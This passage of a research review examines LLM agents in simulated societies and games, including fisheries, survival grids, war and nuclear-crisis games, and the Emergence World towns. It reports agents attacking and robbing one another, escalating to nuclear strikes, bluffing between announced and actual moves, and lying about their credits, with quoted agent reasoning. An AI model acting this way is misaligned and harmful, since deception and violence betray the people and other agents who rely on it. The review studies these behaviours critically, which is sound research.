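One player does less harm in a larger group. From a full stock, one intensive player in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by about 16%. In a group of 64, that player reduces it by less than 1% but still doubles its own take. A player in a large group can therefore overuse the resource with hardly any visible effect until many others do the same.

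Willis and colleagues asked Claude, GPT and Gemini for collective strategies, meaning ones that put the group first. They scored groups from 0% (the lowest total reward possible in the game) to 100% (the highest). Groups that used only Claude's or only GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. Groups that used only Gemini's did well with four members but reached only about 50% with 64, so asking Gemini to put the group first was not enough to protect the resource at that size.

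The researchers then simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy other users who earned more. With groups of four, 56% of users ended up with collective strategies and the groups scored 91%. With groups of 64, only 19% did, and the score fell to 15%. The researchers scripted the selfish attitude but not its spread, which came from the imitation rule rather than from agents changing their minds. Users could choose any of the three models, so the final populations were mixed, and mixing models did not save the resource.

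Willis and colleagues gave their agents no way to communicate with or punish one another. The agents' strategies could respond to earlier rounds, but the agents could not rewrite them during the game. A group in GovSim, by contrast, can discuss a bad month and agree to take less. The large groups in Willis and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence about many assistants acting separately for different users than about a simulated town whose residents meet every day.

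These newer studies show that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of October 2026. Most of the models they tested are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses GovSim, but its teams ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all older models. Larger models generally did better in GovSim, so a current flagship might well sustain the lake. But the results for the pasture and the energy reserve are reasons to test it on more than one resource, and under real scarcity.

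### An empty lake without a quarrel

When GovSim's agents did talk, they rarely scolded one another. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the messages from their more successful models into categories. About 54% were negotiation, 45% were information or proposed solutions, and 1% were excuses or punishment. The sorting was rough, since a human checker agreed with 72% of the detailed labels, and some of the negotiation was disagreement. But even agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject rather than defend their catch.

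The newcomer experiment shows how polite such an exchange can be. Luke, the newcomer, has instructions in his persona to take risks and break the rules. In one month, the group of five takes 80 of the lake's 100 tons, and Luke takes 40 of them. John says he is concerned and asks whether Luke would consider changing his approach. Luke thanks everyone for the "warm welcome", admits that he has been aggressive and suggests a meeting about a sustainable plan.

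Agents may even be too reluctant to act against one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a GovSim fishery write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or remove someone from the group. In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to remove a member, including some that would have saved the others, but almost never passed them.

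An empty lake is therefore evidence that the agents handled a conflict of interest badly, not that they were hostile. The fish can run out because the agents never worked out the limit, because each expected the others to take too much, or because nobody would enforce a rule. Showing hostility would take separate evidence, such as an agent giving up some of its own catch to make sure a rival got less.

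## Do such agents fight, steal or deceive when nobody tells them to?

Some do, but how often depends heavily on the model, and in some well-known examples the agents were given more instruction than you would guess from the summaries. GovSim's fishers could harm one another only by taking too many fish. In the simulations below, agents can attack, rob or invade, so a harmful act is a choice recorded in the log. Whether it counts as unprompted depends on how far the prompt pushed the agent towards it.

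### Two agents with nothing to eat

In Sugarscape, a classic simulation from 1996, simple agents follow fixed rules as they compete for resources on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a similar world. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stands still, and it gains 50 from a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

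The main prompt lists these rules but gives the agents no personality, goal or instruction to stay alive. It does include the options to share energy and to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". The form each agent fills in at every step has optional lines for sharing and attacking.

In the harshest test, two agents running on the same model started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at best roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but their percentages, averages and spreads are consistent with six trials for each model and prompt.

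| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest evidence here of unscripted violence between copies of one model. Some of the attackers were polite. One ended its message with "No hard feelings," and another wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

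Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to a survival instinct and say that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't show a clear effect of size. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro.

A second experiment also complicates the idea of an instinct, because reluctance to die didn't predict willingness to attack. Agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Claude-3.5-Haiku, which had never attacked anyone, complied in only a third of trials, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, complied every time.

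The "game" version added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. With that sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six instead of five, assuming each version had six trials. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its original aggression was genuine, because the model attacked less when it had reason to think nothing was at stake. But the result also shows how much one sentence can change the model's behavior. With so few trials, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

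The researchers also ran populations of up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps in a world with food. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini agents did not. Starvation was therefore not necessary for violence. It is hard to tell how much starvation adds, because the two experiments differed in many ways besides the food supply.

### Robbers who were told to rob

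*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports far more theft. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each start with ten units of land and two of food, and eat one unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim either resists or concedes, and an agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate.

The set-up follows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. In all four baseline runs, the agents ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robberies made up 39.1% of actions before the agents came under a single ruler and 3.7% afterwards.

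However, the prompts contained instructions to behave this way. They described each agent as self-centred and free of ethical restraint, and stated that robbery could raise its social position while farming could not. They also included the line "If food is less than 1, your next action will be to rob food."

Hunger can't account for the robberies, because farming produces plenty:

food = land × u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

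An agent with ten units of land therefore harvests five units of food on average, five times what it eats. Only one harvest in ten falls below a day's needs. Robbery is much less certain when the victim resists, as about 80% did before there was a ruler. The chance that agent A beats agent B depends on their strengths:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Strengths average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so an agent 0.2 stronger than its opponent wins only about 55% of its fights. An agent that only wants to eat has good reason to farm.

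When Dai and colleagues restricted GPT-3.5 to its most likely words, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. Robbery was apparently the model's most likely response to this prompt, which also fits the idea that the prompt drove the robberies. Changing the number that represented an agent's aggressiveness had no clear effect.

The peace that followed was partly scripted as well. Once an agent had conceded, its prompt barred it from acting against its superior or refusing the superior's demands. The simulation shows that GPT-3.5 can act out Hobbes's story when told to, but it is not evidence that agents steal unprompted.

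### One model in charge of eight nations

In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a single model played all eight nations in a 14-day simulation. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Each combination of model and scenario had ten runs.

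The prompt told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and to consider their nation's objectives. Some of those objectives clashed. Orange wanted its historic borders back "by all available means, including military interventions", and was rated 10 out of 10 for aggression. Its neighbour, Purple, wanted to promote peace and was rated 2. The conflict of interest and much of Orange's hostility were therefore scripted, but the other nations had no comparable instructions to attack.

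The table shows violent acts and nuclear attacks as a share of all actions, including messages. The neutral scenario began without an incident, and the other began just after one nation invaded another.

| Model | Violent, neutral | Nuclear, neutral | Violent, after invasion | Nuclear, after invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.00% |
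| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 0.55% | 0.13% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.81% | 0.18% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 6.36% | 7.09% |

Nuclear actions can be catastrophic even when they make up a small percentage of all actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run among roughly 570 actions in total. Before one full nuclear attack, GPT-3.5, playing the nation Red, wrote in its private reasoning that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons and that Red had to neutralise the threat.

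These figures count only attacks that agents chose to make. A separate model described the consequences each day, but its descriptions did not add to the count. This matters because a model that narrates events freely could invent an act of sabotage that no agent chose.

Rivera and colleagues focus on an escalation score, which can give a misleading picture of violence. They sort actions into six levels of severity, from de-escalation (x = 1) to nuclear attack (x = 6), and assign each level a weight:

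weight = 2^x − 4, which gives −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60.

A nation's score for the day is the sum of the weights of its actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 even though it used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, and military exercises and other threatening gestures add to the score even if nobody gets hurt. The score alone would therefore make GPT-4 look like the more dangerous model.

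The nations' goals contributed to the violence, at least for GPT-3.5, which took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when the researchers removed the goals but kept the history between the nations. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no significant change, but they had taken very few such actions to begin with. Across several models, Purple was among the more violent nations despite its peaceful brief, perhaps because Orange threatened its territory.

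GPT-4-Base, which had received no instruction tuning or safety training, was by far the most violent model. This fits the idea that training to please keeps simulated societies calm. But the base model also had trouble with the task. It sometimes filled in the field for its reasoning with "blahblah blahblah blah", the opening of *Star Wars* or text copied from the prompt. Some of its attacks may have been arbitrary picks from a list, so the difference between GPT-4 and its base version can't be attributed to politeness alone.

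### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models met six times and each model played itself once, so only three of the 21 games were between copies of one model. On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The agents decided how to respond to scripted crises, which included a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

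Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or something more severe, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, because the program occasionally replaced an agent's choice with a more severe one. The figures for tactical weapons may include such accidents too.

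In one of the three games between copies, a Claude leader launched an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" against another Claude leader on the fifth turn. It recognised that both were in a dangerous spiral that risked catastrophe, but reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. Identical weights did not stop the two from fighting, though this was a single game.

No agent in any game chose any of the eight options that made concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may make giving way harder for models than escalating, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either explanation would be hard to reconcile with the agents in earlier sections, who gave in to almost any suggestion. The difference may be in what the agents stood to lose. In Smallville, Isabella lost nothing by allowing a Shakespeare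 reading at her party, while Payne's leaders could lose territory or their regime.

Payne's rates aren't directly comparable with those of Rivera and colleagues, so his much higher figures don't mean that newer models are more violent. Payne counted games in which a model ever crossed a threshold, while Rivera's team counted individual actions, including harmless messages. Payne also started every game in a crisis between two nuclear powers, while Rivera's neutral scenario began with no incident.

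### Saying one thing and doing another

On each turn, Payne had the leaders announce a move publicly and choose one privately. Over 329 turns, the three models made about 650 such pairs of choices. Claude and GPT-5.2 made the move they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did 50% of the time.

Claude was most reliable when little was at stake. On a severity scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, its moves matched its announcements 84% of the time below 200. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its moves were more severe than announced, as were 60% above 500.

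Payne calls this spontaneous deception. By a behavioural definition, many of these mismatches do count. But an agent that must fill in a public announcement and a private action separately can infer that the two may differ, so the format itself suggests bluffing. Whether the agents meant to mislead is a harder question, and two of Payne's main examples don't settle it:

- Claude announced "Nuclear Posturing" and then made a strategic nuclear threat. Payne presents its explanation as an admission of strategy. But the passage he quotes explains why Claude went further than it expected its opponent to go, and says nothing about misleading anyone.
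- GPT-5.2 signalled restraint for most of one game and then struck on the final turn, which Payne describes as exploiting its reputation. On that turn, however, it announced and chose the same level of attack. An accident then turned the attack into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 had bluffed one turn earlier by announcing a more severe move than it made, so at least one mismatch in the game was deliberate. But if Payne's overall counts include accidents, as his account of the final turn does, they overstate how often the models chose to break their word.

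Sahni and colleagues' promotion scenario is a better example of unprompted deception. In two of its seven runs, an engineer only pretended to motivate the others. Nobody had assigned the engineer the role of deceiver, whereas Morgana's prompt in Avalon did assign her that role. Two runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they suggest that competing for something only one agent can have may be enough to lead an agent to deceive.

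### Does an "attack" option invite attacks?

A sceptic can object that all these experiments give the agents the idea of doing harm. A list of actions that includes "attack" implies that attacking is normal in this world, and language models tend to pick up what is in their prompt. The designer then counts an act as spontaneous even though the prompt listed it as an option.

GPT-4-Base's behavior gives this objection some support. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack was only "We have it! Let's use it." It also chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, close to the 7.4% expected from an agent picking blindly, since two of the 27 available actions were nuclear attacks. The match may be partly a coincidence, because about a fifth of its actions were messages and a nation needed nuclear weapons before it could use them.

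The objection explains much less about the tuned models. GPT-4 had the same 27 actions and never used a violent one in ten neutral runs. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Haiku received the same rules and empty world, yet GPT-4o attacked in most trials while Haiku shared its energy. Listing an action is also not enough to make agents choose it. None of Dai's agents ever donated anything and none of Payne's made a concession, although those options were just as visible.

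The situation can lead agents into conflict even when the model stays the same. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons about one time in six when there was no deadline and every time when there was one. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the stakes differed as well as the time limit, but the model had the same options in both.

The exact wording of the attack option seems to matter little. Masumori and Ikegami tried "attack" and "attack and eliminate" in place of "attack and kill" and found similar behaviour. However, every version offered an attack, and none gave agents a milder way to take a neighbour's energy, such as stealing half of it.

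The objection therefore can't explain why rates differ, but it could explain part of every rate above zero. To measure that part, researchers could leave harmful actions off the list, let agents describe what they want to do in their own words, and have a program work out the consequences. If a starving agent came up with theft by itself, that would be much stronger evidence than if it filled in a line marked "Attack".

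### What the violent cases have in common

The table compares the four simulations by what set the agents against each other and how far the prompt pushed them towards harm.

| Simulation | What the agents competed for | Harm on offer | Push in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, two agents | The last energy in the world | Killing the other agent | None beyond the rules |
| Dai and colleagues | Food, land and rank | Robbery | Strong: agents are selfish, free of ethics and must rob when short of food |
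| Rivera and colleagues | Territory and influence | Attacks, invasion, nuclear weapons | Strong for Orange, weaker for the others |
| Payne | Territory and survival of the regime | Conventional and nuclear war | A severe crisis, sometimes with a deadline |

In each case, the agents competed for something scarce, could take a harmful action, and had an individual stake in the outcome. The scarce thing need not be food, as long as one side's gain is another's loss. Dai's agents could feed themselves by farming, and the nations simulated with GPT-3.5 went to war over territory and security. The individual stake need not be a written goal either, since Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in their prompt and only told each agent that it would die without energy.

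These conditions make harm possible but don't guarantee it. Five of the eight models in the two-agent test never attacked, even though all three conditions were present. The fishers who wrote their own laws faced the same conditions and almost never expelled anyone. One difference is that expelling a fisher took a vote, whereas a starving agent on the grid could kill its neighbour without asking anyone. Agents inclined to agree with one another may be more dangerous when they can act alone than when they must first propose the harm to the group. Researchers could test this by letting the fishers expel a rival without a vote.

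## Why did single-model towns with the same rules range from no crime to extinction?

In Emergence World, a simulated town, an agent can punch, rob or set fires on its own, but it needs most of its neighbours to agree before it can change a law or remove a resident.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, with the same ten characters in every copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all ten agents in one town, and Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each controlled all ten in another. The fifth mixed all four models. One single-model town ended with no recorded crimes, and two ended with no living residents.

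### How an agent stays alive

Each agent has a name and a job, such as Kade the risk researcher or Flora the resource strategist. It also has four needs: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Energy falls constantly, and an agent that runs out dies. *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, a secondary account, says an agent dies only after 48 hours without energy.

Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three and earn more by presenting recent achievements at a landmark called the Victory Arch, where their neighbours vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give each other credits or steal them. An agent's survival therefore depends partly on what the others think of it.

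At the town hall, agents propose laws, new tools, new residents or the removal of existing ones. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The program counts the proposer's vote automatically, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes.

The agents have more than 120 tools, from hugging to running code. Three are crimes: punching someone, taking all of a victim's credits (up to ten), and setting a building on fire for four hours.

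Akkil and colleagues say theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding were forbidden, but the rule texts they print forbid less than that. They describe three ways of showing the agents the rules: a constitution at the town hall, notes in each agent's prompt, and warnings in the tool descriptions.

| | Original constitution | Notes in the prompt | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | No ban | Criminal | Illegal |
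| Theft | No ban | Illegal and risky | Criminal |
| Arson | No ban | No ban | "Extreme criminal act" |
| Deception | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Hoarding | No ban | No ban | No ban |

The prompt also gave agents reasons to break the rules. It listed punching and intimidating among the ways to restore influence, just before a warning that physical violence is criminal. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had instructions in its persona to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was to take what it could. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which seems to describe who would use it rather than forbid its use.

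Much of the conflict was therefore scripted, so a single punch in this town is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. Comparing the towns is more useful because they all had the same personas, tools and incentives.

### Five towns after 15 days

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*. Most of the proposal figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

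| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 proposals | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 proposals | 63% |

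Gizmodo presents the approval rates as the share of proposals that passed, but Emergence AI gives Claude's 98% as a share of votes, so the other rates are probably shares of votes too. Akkil and colleagues also place the mixed town's rate close to or below 55%, which doesn't fit 63%, while the company's summary puts it between 55% and 85%.

### Two violent towns, one of them extinct

Crime alone can't explain why Grok's agents died, because Gemini's agents committed crimes just as often, with both towns averaging about 45 a day. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill anyone outright.

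The mix of crimes differed, though. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* divides Grok's 183 crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. For Gemini, Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons. The remaining 65 crimes were presumably thefts. If so, Gemini's agents robbed one another about four times a day, compared with about 18 times a day for Grok's. A theft can take everything the victim has, which can leave them unable to recharge.

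But theft moves credits without destroying them, so somebody in the Grok town should still have been able to recharge. The Grok version of Mira, the behaviour analyst, for example, had about 15 credits but didn't recharge, even as she told everyone she was at 0% energy and dying. The Grok model was also the version without a separate reasoning step. Poor planning may have contributed to the deaths as much as crime did. If the 48-hour rule is right, any agents that starved had run out of energy by about the second day.

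Agents in the Grok town tended toward crime almost from the start. According to the town's log, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first evening, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. Flora robbed Anchor less than 75 minutes later. Each attack gave the victim a reason to retaliate. These early attacks don't fit the company's suggestion that long runs give agents time to turn to crime. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the company's researchers think the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

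GPT-5-mini's town had almost no crime, but its agents did very little of anything. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, writes that they forgot to put their own survival first. They never voted, and they declared only one relationship out of 90 possible links from one agent to another. The town was calm because its agents were incapable, and there is no sign that they were cooperating. A ranking by crime alone would put this town nearly level with Claude's, even though everyone in it died within a week.

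### 332 votes, about seven of them against

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the run, they added 32 articles to a constitution that began with five. They did this with hardly any opposition, although they were prompted to approach proposals critically and not to "simply vote 'for' everything".

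Emergence AI calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic, but part of the 98% may come from how the town counts votes. A proposal passes once six agents have backed the proposer, and the Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting stops then, the last three agents never get to object. The rate also leaves out anything agents settled in comments or by revising a draft before the vote.

Even so, agents who disagreed could have voted early, and almost none did. The Claude town also had little variety in its relationships. Agents can label one another with any of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or romantic partner, and Claude's agents used only five, compared with nine in the Gemini town and twelve in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues measured how evenly the agents used these labels with Simpson's index:

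D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one type's share of all declared relationships.

D is the chance that two relationships picked at random (with replacement) are of different types. Five equally common types would give 0.80. The Claude town scored 0.65, so a few types dominated. The Gemini town had nine types and hundreds of crimes but scored only 0.68, so low diversity in relationships doesn't guarantee peace.

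Sharing a model can't by itself explain why Claude's agents voted almost unanimously, because agents in the all-Gemini and all-Grok towns voted no considerably more often. The mixed-model town had the lowest approval rate of the four that voted, as you'd expect if sharing a model makes agents agree more readily, but this is weak evidence because each town was run only once.

### The town without crime had the most confirmed lies

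Lies are harder to detect than punches or fires, which leave a clear record, because agents tell them in ordinary speech. To find them, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against records such as credit transfers, agents' balances and vote results.

| Town | Flags | False pleas of poverty | Other confirmed lies | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
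|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical false plea, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left, was about to shut down and needed one credit. The ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. A memory error is a less plausible explanation here than for Isabella's invented announcement in Smallville, because the program put the agent's current balance into its prompt at the start of every turn.

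The 11 declared experiments also involved false claims. In one, Anvil, whose job was to design new capabilities, asked Spark, the innovation leader, to publish a falsehood in a blog or billboard post so they could measure the town's reaction. Akkil and colleagues set these cases aside because they couldn't decide whether an experiment that the town's laws encouraged should count as deception. Claude's town has the most confirmed cases of deception whether or not the experiments are counted.

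Claude's 29 flags don't show that it lies more readily than the other models. The audit counts each message separately, so one story told to five neighbours counts as five cases, and the 29 flags came from only about six episodes. All ten of Claude's agents were also alive for the whole run. Per day, the town had 1.2 confirmed false pleas, hardly more than the one a day in the Grok town. Claude's lies were also easy to check, whereas half of the flags in the Gemini town were for claims that couldn't be checked against any record. The classifier was itself a Gemini model, which may have made it more lenient towards that town's agents.

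The audit shows that an absence of crime is poor evidence of honesty. It is also unclear whether the rules banned deception. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the things they forbade, but elsewhere they say the category that contains it breaks no explicit rule. The texts they print fit the second description. If deception was not banned, Claude's agents obeyed every ban they were given and still misled their neighbours.

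The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until nine days after the start, so someone who inspected it after a week would have found neither crime nor deception. Akkil and colleagues argue that each town's course was visible within the first week. That may be true of crime, but it was not true of deception in the Claude town. A two-day run like Smallville's would have been far too short to reveal it.

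Attempts at other kinds of dishonesty mostly failed. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote deals and no completed bribes. In one of the vote deals, the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

They also counted three false claims about the state of the world, one of which may have been an honest mistake about Lux, a resident who didn't exist. Agents in the mixed town had approved a proposal to create Lux, and the town hall had marked it as carried out, but Lux never appeared. Survivors wrote Lux a welcome letter. An agent who spoke of Lux as real may have believed the town hall's record.

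### Flora, Mira and the mixed town

In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. The table compares each model's violations as a share of its actions in the mixed town with the same rate in its single-model town.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations | Rate in the mixed town | Rate in its own town |
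|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes normative drift, meaning that agents adjust to how those around them behave. They suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. That may be right, but the Grok agents shared the town with its two worst offenders. There were also fewer Grok agents to carry on the chains of retaliation that had started so quickly in the all-Grok town. And the two towns differ in which characters Grok played, as well as in who its neighbors were, since it played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one.

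The increase for Claude is even harder to interpret. Kade committed all three violations on the tenth day, threatening Flora and then robbing her twice. Flora had already burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its peers. But Kade was retaliating against one arsonist in one episode, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, did nothing similar. Nobody burned down a house in the Claude town, so we can't tell from its record of no crime how Claude's agents would have responded to arson there.

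The model doesn't fully explain the violence either. In the mixed town, Anchor, Flora and Mira all ran on Gemini. Anchor was instructed to create conflict but committed only three violations, compared with 114 for Flora and 102 for Mira. Anchor took fewer actions, but its violation rate was also much lower, at 0.6% compared with 7.8% for Flora. Flora and Mira had become romantic partners, according to Avaz, and began committing arson together. Their history together may have influenced their behavior as much as the model did.

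Crime in the mixed town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had learned some restraint. But according to the company's summary, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, so there may simply have been fewer agents left to commit crimes. One of the seven, Mira, cast the deciding vote for her own removal and wrote in her diary that it was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Unlike the fishers, these agents voted a member out, though she agreed to it.

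### 237 violations or 352 crimes?

The mixed town has two crime totals, 352 and 237, and neither Akkil and colleagues nor the company's summary explains the difference. The paper defines crimes as successful punches, thefts and arsons. The GitHub page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* also lists intimidation under public order. The most likely explanation is that 352 includes threats and 237 mostly leaves them out.

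Even that doesn't fit exactly, because the 237 includes Kade's one threat. The paper also lists 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another, possibly because someone counted each fire twice. Correcting that would account for only 28 of the missing 115. A third total, the classifier's 600, is higher still because it includes failed attempts, mentions of crimes and suspected lies.

The mixed town ranks between Grok's town, with 183 crimes, and Gemini's, with 683, whether its own total was 237 or 352. The breakdown by agent covers only the 237 crimes, so the claim that two agents caused 91% of the harm applies to that count.

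### One run, cheap models and a company with something to sell

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. The ten agents in a town also spend two weeks reacting to one another, so they are not ten independent tests of a model, and one early punch can set off a feud. Without the spread across runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 683 crimes and 183 is due to chance.

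The experiment used mostly cheap models because running agents constantly for 15 days is expensive. Akkil and colleagues describe the models as matched by cost, but they are only loosely matched. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above Haiku, while GPT-5-mini is a small model. Claude's agents may have survived partly because they were better at planning, which would make their town weaker evidence about how peaceful the model is.

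Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It builds agents for businesses, and it concludes that they need formally verified safety, meaning limits that the software enforces and that engineers can check mathematically. Gizmodo points out that the company sells this. None of the five towns tested it. Verdict quotes the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep such systems predictable. The lies told in the Claude town support his position better than its crime record does, because the town went 15 days without a crime even though the tools for crime were available and only the model's own restraint prevented it.

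A second set of runs could settle some of this. The GitHub page announces towns on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a version of Grok 4.2 that does reason, and Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) reported in July that a second season had started. If the new Grok agents rob each other as often as the old ones did but remember to recharge, poor planning was probably what killed the old ones. If they stop robbing each other, poor planning may have contributed to the original violence too.

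These limits make it unwise to rank the models. They matter less for the conclusion that sharing a model does not by itself produce peace, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that. Ten copies of Gemini fought for 15 days, and ten copies of Grok were attacking one another on the first evening.

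## Does smooth cooperation come from shared values or from politeness?

Claude's agents in Emergence World went 15 days without a crime, while copies of Gemini and Grok fought under the same rules. Agents like Claude's may get along because they agree on how to treat one another. Or they may just be polite, and we could infer little from that about what they would choose if they had to give something up. Both kinds of agent would behave alike when life is easy, but they should behave differently when food runs short or a neighbour cheats.

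Here, an agent has a value if it favours a kind of outcome, such as a fair split, in many situations and gives something up to get it. Politeness is a tendency to use agreeable language and go along with what others suggest. Neither definition requires the agent to have feelings.

### Why copies might share values

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and every copy of a model has the results of that training in its weights. Two people dividing a harvest may disagree about what share is fair, but two copies of one model with the same facts will probably agree, so neither has much reason to object. Claude's agents may likewise have approved almost every proposed law because any of them could have written it.

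Some agents also gave energy to others when this brought their own death closer. In Masumori and Ikegami's test without food, Claude-3.5-Haiku's agents did so in most trials.

The argument depends on which values the copies share. If each copy wants the highest income for itself, their identical values put them in conflict, as with the two copies at the lake. Peace requires a value that concerns the whole group, such as fairness or the town's welfare.

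### Why it might only be politeness

Preference training may well reward answers that sound considerate, but raters rarely see how an answer affects a fishery three months later. Training could therefore shape an agent's phrasing more reliably than its choice between catching 10 and 12 tons of fish. Several simulations are consistent with this. Survivor players pledged alliances to others and then voted against them, and one starving agent apologised as it attacked.

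Politeness can also look like principle. An agent that accepts whichever proposal comes first will support a fair one as readily as an agent that cares about fairness, so only an unfair proposal would show the difference between them.

### What each explanation predicts

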